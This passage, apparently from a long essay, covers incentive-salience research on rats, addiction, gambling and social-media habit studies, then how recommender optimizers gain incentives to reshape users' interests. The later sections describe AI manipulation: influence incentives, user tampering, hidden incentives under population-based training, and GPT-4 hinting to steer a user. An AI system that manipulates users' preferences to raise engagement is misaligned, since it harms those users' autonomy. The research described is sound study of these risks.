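Allowing a negative κ instead of adding a shift would reverse the ranking of similar rewards. At κ = −1, three salt solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, making the nastiest one the best. A shift raises all three values by the same amount and keeps them in order. However, the model then has two forms, and the modeller chooses between them according to whether the cue's value changes sign. The model doesn't predict when that change will happen.

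### A cue for something disgusting

The most striking evidence for the gain comes from an experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-authored the theory) and Berridge trained 12 rats with three levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and the third signalled nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

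After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

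A learner that stores only a value can't do this. Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the lever appears and no salt follows, the outcome is better than expected, so the error is 0 − (−1) = 1 and the value rises to −0.5. A second appearance raises it to −0.25, and further ones bring it closer to zero but never above it. The lever could therefore become less repellent but not attractive. And the rats approached it on its first appearance, before they could have learned from the missing salt.

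Later that day the rats tasted the salt again and showed signs of enjoying it. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since. If they had relied on stored values, the pleasant taste should have made the lever more attractive from then on.

In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues summarize, researchers used tones instead of levers and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the brain's reward circuits. The neurons normally responded strongly to the tone for sugar but not to the tone for salt. When the rats lacked sodium, the neurons responded at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again.

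The salt experiments separate wanting from learned value but not from liking. In the 2013 experiment, more than 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or made similar movements when they saw the salt lever. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that tasting salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but when the rats lacked sodium, it produced larger peaks than sugar did. Its authors knew of no other food that can switch between punishment and reward like this. An app's cues may vary in how strongly they attract people without being able to change as dramatically as salt does.

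### How repeated exposure raises the gain

Hunger raises the gain for a few hours, but Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs can raise it for years. In some individuals, repeated doses with breaks between them make the dopamine system release more dopamine in response to the drug, a change called sensitization. A sensitized system overreacts when the person meets a drug cue, especially in a place where they have used the drug before, rather than all the time. In the worked example, sensitization would raise κ from 1 to 2 and keep it there without changing how the snack tastes.

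Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving rats two cues in a row, then sugar. The first cue is the earliest signal that sugar is coming, and the second comes right before the sugar and makes rats most eager. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the model gives the first cue a pull of 0.9 whatever κ is, because no reward follows it directly. The second cue's pull is κ, so sensitization should strengthen only the response to that cue. In normal rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded most to the first cue, as expected of a prediction error signal. After repeated large doses of amphetamine and a month's wait, the strongest response shifted towards the second cue, while the response to the sugar itself did not change. The shift appeared from the first presentations and was larger when the rats also had amphetamine in their blood. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on the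 assumption that the two cues separate prediction from wanting.

Sensitization may explain why rats' cocaine seeking grows during abstinence, an increase that stored values could not explain. Heavy use also causes tolerance, which hides sensitization for days or weeks after the last dose. As tolerance fades, the stronger response to cues reappears. Rats that take cocaine in short binges, as many people do, become more sensitized than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day.

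The theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking, but critics have often read it as claiming that people stop enjoying the drug. Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame for this misreading, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking gradually declining. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

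Some researchers argue that addiction involves too little dopamine activity, not an overreaction. Brain scans often show fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions, and the study of cocaine users in *Neuron* found weakened prediction errors. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy use may cause the loss of receptors, and that a laboratory without drugs may suppress a sensitized response. Cocaine users did show heightened dopamine responses when researchers let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a weak response to the setting. Treatment results have provided little support for theories centred on dopamine. Regier (2026), in *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*,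 notes that drugs acting on dopamine looked promising in animals but mostly failed in people, and sometimes made them worse.

Drugs may not be the only cause of sensitization. Rats approach a cue that predicts food half the time more eagerly than one that predicts it every time, and experience with uncertain rewards increases their later response to amphetamine. Robinson and Berridge originally limited their theory to drugs, but they now think that gambling, food or sex alone can sensitize some people's dopamine systems. The evidence in humans is mostly that people who have problems with these behaviours react more strongly to related cues than others do, which doesn't show that the behaviour caused the difference.

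### Can learning theories absorb the findings?

The salt experiments are strong evidence against the 2003 proposal by McClure, Daw and Montague that incentive salience is the stored value of a cue. The rats became keener only on the salt lever, which also counts against other theorists' suggestion that dopamine makes all actions more vigorous.

A rat that plans could work out that the lever is now valuable, because it knows the lever means salt and senses that its body needs salt. But rats' planning often seems to depend on having tasted the outcome in the relevant state. Rats that had learned to dislike sugar kept pressing a lever for it until they tasted it again. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that planners can work out the new value at once but are unsure of it, so older habits control behavior until another taste removes the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues replied that a planner that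 had realized a goal was valuable would not drop it each time a cue disappeared, whereas cue-triggered pressing fades as soon as the cue goes. Planning also doesn't explain why a rat would gnaw a metal lever that has never tasted of salt.

The two sides have since come closer to agreement. Peter Dayan, a co-author of the 1997 paper on dopamine and prediction errors, wrote *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* with Berridge (Dayan and Berridge, 2014). They agreed that the rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste had been. They called this a form of model-based learning, though a much simpler one than planning. Even rats without a neocortex can revalue what they have learned when they lack salt. Dayan and Berridge also criticized the κ equation for describing how a cue's pull changes without explaining how the brain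 calculates the change.

Later models fill part of that gap by storing a separate value for each kind of reward. In *Reward Bases* (2024), current drives such as hunger set the weight of each value. If the lever predicts one unit of saltiness, a weight of −1 makes it repellent. When the body runs short of sodium, the weight becomes +1 and the lever is attractive at once. The brain can use ordinary prediction errors to learn how much saltiness the lever predicts. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) takes a related approach, giving a standard learner a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. The salt experiments therefore rule out a brain that stores only one score per cue, but the brain could still learn through prediction errors.

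The amphetamine experiments are harder to explain. If a cue attracts an animal because its body needs the reward the cue predicts, the animal should also like the reward more when it arrives. That happened with salt, but amphetamine increased wanting without increasing liking. A learning model can reproduce the amphetamine result by letting the drug alter its weights directly, but it then contains something very similar to κ.

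*Reward Bases* also gives dopamine both roles, with prediction errors in its brief bursts and drives in its steady background activity. Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations*, combine the roles differently. Redish is one of the authors. They point out that Zhang's κ would also magnify costs, so a highly salient drug cue followed by harm should put users off more than usual, whereas people with addictions are often hard to deter. Their own rule puts the gain into learning:

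V ← V + αδκ

They calculate κ from the present error δ and the recent average error δ̄. Without a further term for delay, κ = 1 + log[(δ + δ̄)² + 1]. If δ̄ is 0.5, a good surprise of 0.5 gives a κ of 1.69, while a disappointment of the same size gives a κ of 1, so the good surprise raises the value more than the disappointment lowers it. Simulated users became less sensitive to costs and more impatient for the drug. But κ affects only how much a learner learns from an error, so on its own it can't explain why the salt lever attracted rats before they had any error to learn from. In 2024, *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* still called it a challenge to explain dopamine's roles in learning and motivation with a single theory.

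### Two predictions for someone using a feed

Suppose the viewer from the Kuaishou example has used the feed every evening for a year. If something kept her prediction errors above zero, as Redish proposed drugs do, her stored value for opening the app would have grown beyond anything the clips deliver. She would choose the app over better alternatives, even as its downsides grew. A week without the app would not change that value.

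If the feed had instead made her respond more strongly to its cues, her urges would come in bursts. A notification badge would trigger a strong desire to open the app, which would fade once the phone was out of sight. Stress or excitement could make the urge stronger from one hour to the next. It could also return at full strength after a week away, even though she would enjoy the clips no more than she did at the start.

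In both cases she would want the app more than she enjoyed it. Separate ratings of wanting and liking, like those a trial has collected from chatbot users, could reveal this gap but not its cause. Ratings can also miss some wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a saline solution and a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both were worthless but pressed the button for cocaine more often.

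Researchers could distinguish the theories by measuring how hard she works for the feed when she first sees its badge after a change in her state, before she has used the app again. They could count how many times she presses a button to unlock the feed, with the badge visible and with it hidden, and repeat the test on another day after a stressful task. If a stored value drives her, the stress should make no difference, because she has learned nothing new about the feed. If the gain has risen, she should press more, mainly while the badge is visible. They would also need to ask how much she expects to enjoy the clips, since pressing more could be a sensible plan if she expects a funny video to calm her down.

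## Whether feeds and apps act on reward learning as drugs do

Cocaine acts on dopamine chemically, but a feed can affect its viewer's brain only through what she sees and hears. So nothing holds her prediction errors above zero in the way Redish supposed a drug does. If the feed's rewards keep the same average, her average error falls to zero, as it does for any natural reward. Individual clips still surprise her, but the good and bad surprises cancel out.

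Drugs also raise dopamine more than natural rewards do. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) reviews measurements from the nucleus accumbens of laboratory animals, where food raised dopamine by 37 per cent, sex roughly doubled it, and injected stimulants increased it at least fivefold. Other methods show a smaller gap. Neurons that responded to cues for both cocaine and sugar responded only about 50 per cent more strongly to the cocaine cues. In mouse experiments by Pascoli and colleagues, the value of an artificial dopamine reward levelled off even though the surges continued, which narrows the difference further. The values of drugs and apps may therefore both level off, but how high an app's value can settle remains an open question.

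### How a feed could keep its value high

An optimizer chooses better clips as it learns a person's tastes, so the average reward may rise. Suppose it rises by g with every visit. The viewer's prediction error then settles at g/α instead of zero. With g = 0.01 and α = 0.1, her stored value keeps climbing but stays 0.1 below the reward, so she slightly undervalues the feed. She wants it more because it rewards her more, which is how reward learning should work, whatever she thinks of those rewards on reflection. The climb ends when the optimizer can no longer improve, and a mature system may have little room left to do so. For example, Kuaishou's switch to OneRec-V2 raised time in its apps by less than 1 per cent.

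Novelty is another possibility, because a new creator has no stored value and their first good clip comes as a complete surprise. However, the viewer also learns a value for the feed as a source of new creators, and that value soon takes the novelty into account. Novelty can have a further effect only if people find it rewarding in itself. They might, according to the theory White, Clark and Miller (2024) propose in *Digital Being*, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and people feel good when they reduce uncertainty faster than they expected to. According to this theory, people find a fully predictable environment boring and a chaotic one frustrating, so they look for something in between. If so, a feed that supplied a steady stream of small, solvable puzzles would stay attractive. White and colleagues do not test the theory, and they acknowledge that research on the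 harms of social media has not reached a consensus.

More cues can increase use without changing the feed's value. If the viewer opens the app for 18 per cent of the badges she sees, five badges a day lead to about one visit and twenty lead to nearly four. This works only up to a point, because badges that lead to nothing interesting lose their value.

The best-known method is to make rewards unpredictable. Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonhuman gamblers*, describe experiments in which rats choose between a small portion of food that always comes and a large one that often doesn't. If the large portion is five times the size of the small one, the two options yield the same amount of food on average when the large one arrives 20 per cent of the time. When it arrives less often than that, a rat gets more food by choosing the small portion, yet rats tend to stay with the large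 one. A light that flashes whether or not the food arrives may reinforce this preference, because the light can become rewarding in its own right.

The standard learning rule doesn't predict this preference. With a single learning rate, a stored value settles around the true average no matter how irregular the rewards are. Unpredictability alone can push it above that average only if the learner treats good and bad surprises differently.

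### When good surprises count for more

Suppose 30 per cent of clips delight the viewer, giving a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. She learns from good surprises at a rate of 0.3 and from bad ones at a rate of 0.1. Her value V stops drifting when the expected rises and falls balance:

0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.7 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.09/0.16 = 0.56, while the true average is 0.30. At that value, each good clip raises V by 0.13 and each dull one lowers it by 0.056, so the three good clips in every ten offset the seven dull ones. The same rates inflate V by different amounts depending on how often good clips come.

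| Share of good clips (true average) | Value the learner settles on | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

This learner would slightly prefer the irregular feed to one that gave a reward of 0.5 every time, although the steady feed is far better. As in addiction, she overvalues the feed indefinitely, but for a different reason. In Redish's model the error stays positive and the value keeps climbing, whereas here the average error is −0.26 and the value is stable and can never exceed the reward from the best clip. Most visits are worse than she expects, and she learns too little from them. If her two learning rates were swapped, she would settle at a value of 0.13 and undervalue the feed.

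An optimizer doesn't necessarily gain from this. A system like OneRec-V2, which scores one video at a time, gains nothing by including dull clips and shows them only because its predictions are imperfect. The asymmetry makes those errors hurt the platform less than they should.

### Gambling, an addiction without a drug

Gambling shows that a behaviour can become addictive without a drug. In 2013 the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, moved gambling disorder into the same chapter as drug addictions, citing similarities in inheritance and in symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. The biology of the two overlaps only partly. Drug addiction commonly involves a shortage of dopamine receptors, but four imaging studies that Clark reviews did not find this shortage in gamblers. Amphetamine releases less dopamine than normal in people addicted to stimulants, but it released more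 than normal in 12 men with gambling disorder.

Dopamine neurons also seem to learn to predict a jackpot. In one experiment that Clark describes, the striatum responded less to wins and more to the spinning reels in people who had practised on a slot machine than in beginners. The signal had moved from the reward to the cue, as the standard theory predicts for any natural reward. So something other than a prediction error that never reaches zero must keep gamblers playing.

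An extension of Redish's model suggests two possible reasons why people keep valuing a game that loses them money. The first is an early big win. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26 per cent remembered winning the first time they gambled, by an average of $620. An early win is not enough on its own, as an invented example shows. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first win of 10 raises the game's value from 0 to 1. If every later play loses 0.1, the value falls below zero after 23 plays. The second possible reason is that people tend to blame losses on an unlucky day. If this cuts the learning rate for losses to 0.01, the value stays positive for 238 plays.

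Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues looked for this asymmetry directly in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* (2023). Seventeen people with gambling problems, 29 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 34 healthy volunteers repeatedly chose between pairs of images to win points or avoid losing them. When they could win points, the gamblers learned more than the healthy volunteers from good surprises and less from bad ones, which is the pattern in the worked example. When the aim was to avoid losses, the gamblers learned like everyone else.

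The evidence is suggestive at most. The group was small, and learning rates within it did not correlate with gambling severity. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder also learned less from bad surprises, so this half of the pattern is not specific to addiction. Suzuki and colleagues tested people who already had a gambling problem, so they could not tell whether the asymmetry led to the gambling or resulted from it.

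Clark suspects that gambling addiction also depends on other factors, in particular the mistakes people make about chance. Players find a near miss on a slot machine more unpleasant than a clear loss, but it makes them more eager to play again. In an experiment by Clark's group, people with damage to the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, did not show this effect. If such factors are necessary, only some behaviours can become addictive. Clark considers video games the most likely candidate because they get harder as the player improves, which keeps the rewards unpredictable. A feed's rewards are also unpredictable, but it has no obvious equivalent of a near miss or of a loss the viewer might try to win back.

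Some people become addicted to traditional slot machines, even though these machines have fixed odds and don't learn anything about their players. So if a feed turned out to be addictive, its optimizer would not necessarily be the cause.

### What posting records reveal

The Twitter study by Turner and colleagues tested for asymmetric learning as well as habit. Its 2,696 users had taken an online happiness questionnaire and volunteered their account names. The researchers developed their analysis on 1,138 of them, registered it publicly and then repeated it on the other 1,558, which left less room to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

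Their seven models all predict how long a user waits before posting again. Two contain no psychology: the average wait is constant or drifts steadily. A third contains only habit, two contain only reward learning, and two combine them. In the combined models, the learner keeps a running estimate H of their usual wait and a running estimate R̂ of the likes a post will bring. The next wait varies randomly around the average

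ωH + (1 − ω) C/R̂,

where C is the effort of posting and ω is the weight on habit. Suppose a user normally waits one day and expects 10 likes, and C is 20. Reward learning alone would suggest waiting 20/10 = 2 days. With ω at 0.5, the average wait is 1.5 days. If a post then gets 20 likes and the learning rate is 0.2, R̂ rises to 12 and the average wait shortens by four hours. With ω at 0.9, the same post shortens it by only 48 minutes.

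The combined models fitted best in both samples, but they probably understate how much people respond to likes. Real users sped up their posting more after an unusually popular post than simulated users did. Younger users and women relied slightly more on reward learning, while older users and men relied slightly more on habit.

The two combined models differ only in whether good and bad surprises have separate learning rates. The version with separate rates performed better in the first sample, but the simpler version performed better in the second, so Turner and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of asymmetry. The question remains open, though, because in the model with separate rates, frequent posters learned less than others when a post got fewer likes than expected. The worked example requires a difference in this direction, and it would matter most for frequent posters,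 but the association is even weaker than the one between frequent posting and habit.

Lindström and colleagues compared their learning model only with models that left out habit, which made the test easier. Turner and colleagues found that both of their combined models fitted the Twitter data better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. Both studies still found an effect of likes. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent (eight hours) shorter when a user had recently been earning likes at a high rate. On three hobby forums, it was 8 to 18 per cent shorter. Users differed a good deal, and one of the four groups that Lindström and colleagues identified barely responded to likes.

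Likes come from other people, but the platform's ranking system influences how many people see a post and so how many can like it. Neither study recorded what the ranking system did. Both show that people learn from rewards they receive online, which is a precondition for an optimizer to train them, but neither shows that an optimizer has done so.

In Lindström's online experiment, participants posted memes for 25 minutes and received fake likes. They waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. Whoever controls the likes can therefore change how often people post, at least slightly and within a 25-minute session. But the researchers gave out likes on a fixed schedule, whereas an optimizer would adjust them to how each person responded.

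### Paying people to use their phones less

Posting is a small part of what people do on social media, and neither study measured whether people used these platforms more than they wanted to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured this in about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

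Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something now increases later demand for it, and a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. To measure habit formation, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group during the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower during the three weeks after that.

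To measure self-control, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Most of these limits were hard to override, and changes took effect only the next day. Although the tool was optional, 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to use their apps more than they planned without it.

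The two effects reinforce each other. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted, past use builds up a stock of habit, s, which carries over from one three-week period to the next:

s(next) = ρ × (s + x)

Here x is current use, and each unit of s adds λ to it. The payment results imply ρ = 0.30 and λ = 1.15. An extra minute of daily use in one period therefore adds 1.15 × 0.30 = 0.34 minutes in the next, so a cut of 56 minutes left a reduction of 19. If the extra minute continues indefinitely, habit roughly doubles it. Judging by the first three weeks with the limits, self-control problems directly caused about 24 minutes of daily use. Habit raises their full effect to about 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of daily use.

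This figure is perhaps the best estimate of the gap between how much people use these apps and how much they would choose to, but it depends on the model. If habit worked as the equation describes, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own. However, the figure could be too low, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger figure.

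Participants' use recovered slowly after the payments ended. If a drug-like stored value had been driving their use, cutting down would have left that value intact, and use should have returned quickly. The slow recovery fits a learner who tends to repeat what they have recently done, but it also fits people who had found something better to do with the hour. Participants predicted the lasting effect fairly accurately when asked, yet they hardly cut down in the weeks before the payments began, even though doing so would have made the later reductions easier.

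The experiment did not vary what the apps showed, so it cannot show whether an optimizer accounted for any of the 48 minutes. It also took place in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, that short-video feeds have since spread across the platforms and may be among their most engaging features.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

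By the economists' definition, many people are mildly addicted to social media. Clinicians use a stricter definition, which requires loss of control and serious harm. The DSM-5 lists gambling disorder as an addiction and internet gaming disorder as a condition for further research, but it does not include social media addiction. Some researchers think the omission is a mistake. According to *Predictors of Problematic Social Media Use in a Nationally Representative Sample*, they regard gaming and social media problems as forms of a single internet addiction that share signs such as growing tolerance and conflict with other parts of life.

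Estimates of how many people are affected depend heavily on the definition. Cheng and colleagues pooled surveys of 34,798 people in 32 countries and found rates of 5 per cent under the strictest criteria and 13 per cent under looser ones, according to *Socio-Demographic and Attitudinal Correlates of Problematic Social Media Use*. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults who use Instagram. According to Particle News' *USC Study Finds Many Adults Overstate Instagram Addiction*, 18 per cent at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a possible addiction.

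| Measure | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one milder sign of phone addiction, often or always | US adults in the 2020 experiment | 84% |
| At least one more severe sign, often or always | US adults in the 2020 experiment | 41% |
| Agree at least partly that they are addicted | US adults on Instagram | 18% |
| Looser criteria for problematic use | 32 countries | 13% |
| Strictest criteria for problematic use | 32 countries | 5% |
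| Symptoms of a possible clinical addiction | US adults on Instagram | 2% |

The milder signs include checking one's phone on waking, which over 70 per cent of participants in the 2020 experiment did often or always. One objection to a definition this broad is that it could also cover keen hobbyists. Clark gives the example of golfers, who spend heavily on their hobby, think about it constantly and are restless when they can't play, but hardly ever seek treatment.

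Time spent is also a poor guide to problematic use. *Adolescents' Intense and Problematic Social Media Use and Their Well-Being* covers about 155,000 young people in 29 countries, of whom 34 per cent used social media intensely and 7 per cent had problematic use. Intense use was more common in Sweden than in Finland (43 per cent against 27), but problematic use was about half as common (5 per cent against 10).

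Anderson and Wood consider the word "addiction" harmful as well as inaccurate. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". They argue that such coverage leads people to overestimate how addicted they are, and that people who think of themselves as addicted feel less able to change. But in March 2026, in K.G.M. v. Meta, a court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That decision concerned what the companies designed and were responsible for, so it doesn't settle how the platforms affect reward learning.

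"Habit" describes most heavy users better than "addiction", given how Twitter users post and how slowly phone use recovered after the payments ended. But the word can make the problem sound minor and evenly spread, and the 2020 experiment suggests otherwise. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent. A platform that measures success by time spent gains most from the second group.

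## Why an optimizer can gain by changing what people want

An optimizer could end up making someone a heavier user, as an invented example shows. Each time a person opens a feed, the system shows her one of two items. She clicks item A 60 per cent of the time, however often she has seen it. She clicks item B 40 per cent of the time at first, but each showing raises the chance by 5 percentage points, up to 90 per cent.

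| Showings | Expected clicks if the system always shows A | Expected clicks if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.25 |

A system that maximizes clicks over five showings will always choose A, but one that maximizes them over 20 will always choose B. By the eleventh showing, the person clicks B 90 per cent of the time. Both systems have the same objective, more clicks, which doesn't include her tastes. The system with the longer horizon changes them because the first four showings of B get only half a click fewer in total than A would, and B has made up the difference by the ninth.

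Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount later rewards by a factor γ, as the human learner does in the standard equations. In this example, B becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.82. We can't tell from these numbers whether the change is bad for her. B could be chess lessons, which she enjoys more as she learns the game, or videos that make her slightly angrier each time.

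### Incentives in a causal diagram

The system in the example has an influence incentive, because changing the person raises its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram for a recommender contains a decision (which posts to show), a utility (the clicks) and other variables, such as the person's opinions. The system has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can influence the variable and controlling the variable would affect the utility. Such an incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the utility.

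The second condition excludes cases where a system would benefit from a change it can't make. A recommender might earn more clicks if its users had held different opinions before they joined, but it can't change those earlier opinions. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an older definition counted such cases as incentives and so overstated what shapes a system's behaviour.

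Formally, there is an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal plan, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

The right-hand side is the expected number of clicks from the optimal plan. The left-hand side is the expected number if the posts stayed the same but X took the value it would have had after decision d. In the example, let X be the person's chance of clicking B. The best plan over 20 showings earns 15.25 clicks. If her chance had stayed at 40 per cent, as it would after 20 showings of A, the same posts would earn only 8, so the system has an incentive to control X. Over five showings, the best plan shows only A and earns 3 clicks whatever happens to her interest in B, so the system has no incentive to control X. The diagram is the same in both cases. It can show that an incentive is possible, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show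 how strong one incentive is compared with another.

They also suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model would predict what the person would have clicked before the system influenced her. Each showing of B would then count as 0.4 of a click, and the system would choose A at any horizon. For this to work, the prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts.

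### Incentive, capability and intent

A system can have an incentive to change what people want and never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons, including too little data or training. In the example, a system that tries each item a few times and then keeps showing the more popular one will usually settle on A, so it never detects that interest in B grows. The strength of the system's influence on the person also matters. If each showing of B raised her chance of clicking by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5, B would need 401 showings to match A. Carroll and colleagues also point out that no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, so some kinds of influence are available only to systems that optimize over many steps.

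Intent is harder to define. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on an agent's reasons. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. More generally, an agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be at least as good as the one it chose.

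The long-horizon system passes this test. If the person's interest in B were certain to rise on the same schedule whatever she saw, the system could show A four times and B 16 times, and get 15.75 clicks instead of 15.25. So its reason for showing B at the start was to raise her interest, and in this sense it intended to change her. A system can have this kind of intent without awareness, and even if its objective mentions only clicks. Carroll and colleagues stress that saying a system has intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

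An outside observer can apply a version of the test by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts. When Ward and colleagues told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It gave no hint if the user had already said "banana", but still hinted if the user had said "apple". The test can mislead if applied naively. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to know them already, which would imply that it had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

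### When short-sighted learners act far-sightedly

The incentive in the example disappears at short horizons, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that building systems to maximize only the present reward can fail as a remedy. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

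An incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would come to show the behaviour with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually shows it. Short-sighted training is supposed to leave the incentive present but not revealed.

To check whether it stays hidden, they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

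| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, so a learner that counts only the present reward should defect. But always cooperating averages 0, while always defecting averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing B, since the learner gives up some reward now to improve its situation later.

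Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still learned only from its present reward, but learners in large populations now often cooperated because population-based training selected for long-term benefits.

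This happened even when the procedure compared the learners on a single move. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could learn the same correlation without an outer procedure. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

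Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in any topic it put at the top of the page, and groups of users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked what it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the result shows only that a change in training can increase it. Among the less accurate recommenders, population-based training was associated with less change in the users.

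The proposed remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to another. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

Commercial recommenders also have an outer loop, because engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this process might favour long-term manipulation even when each model optimizes a short-term measure. This could happen with Kuaishou's OneRec-V2, because its engineers evaluate it over a longer horizon than the one used in training. If they keep choosing whichever version brings people back more often, they could be selecting for influence that the training does not reward. This is an inference from how the system works, and nobody has shown it happening. A few comparisons between versions also create much weaker selection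 pressure than an automated procedure that replaces a fifth of its learners every round.

### User tampering

Some recommenders are designed to maximize engagement over a whole sequence of recommendations, using reinforcement learning. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied what such a system might learn. They give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records of the two students, but their hidden interests determine what they will click next, and its recommendations can change those interests.

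Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender changing users' interests to increase its long-term reward. They call user tampering learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect those interests. A system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't affect anyone's interests.

In their simulation, a Q-learning system recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarize people. One of the five users began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking left-wing posts and a 10 per cent chance of clicking anything else.

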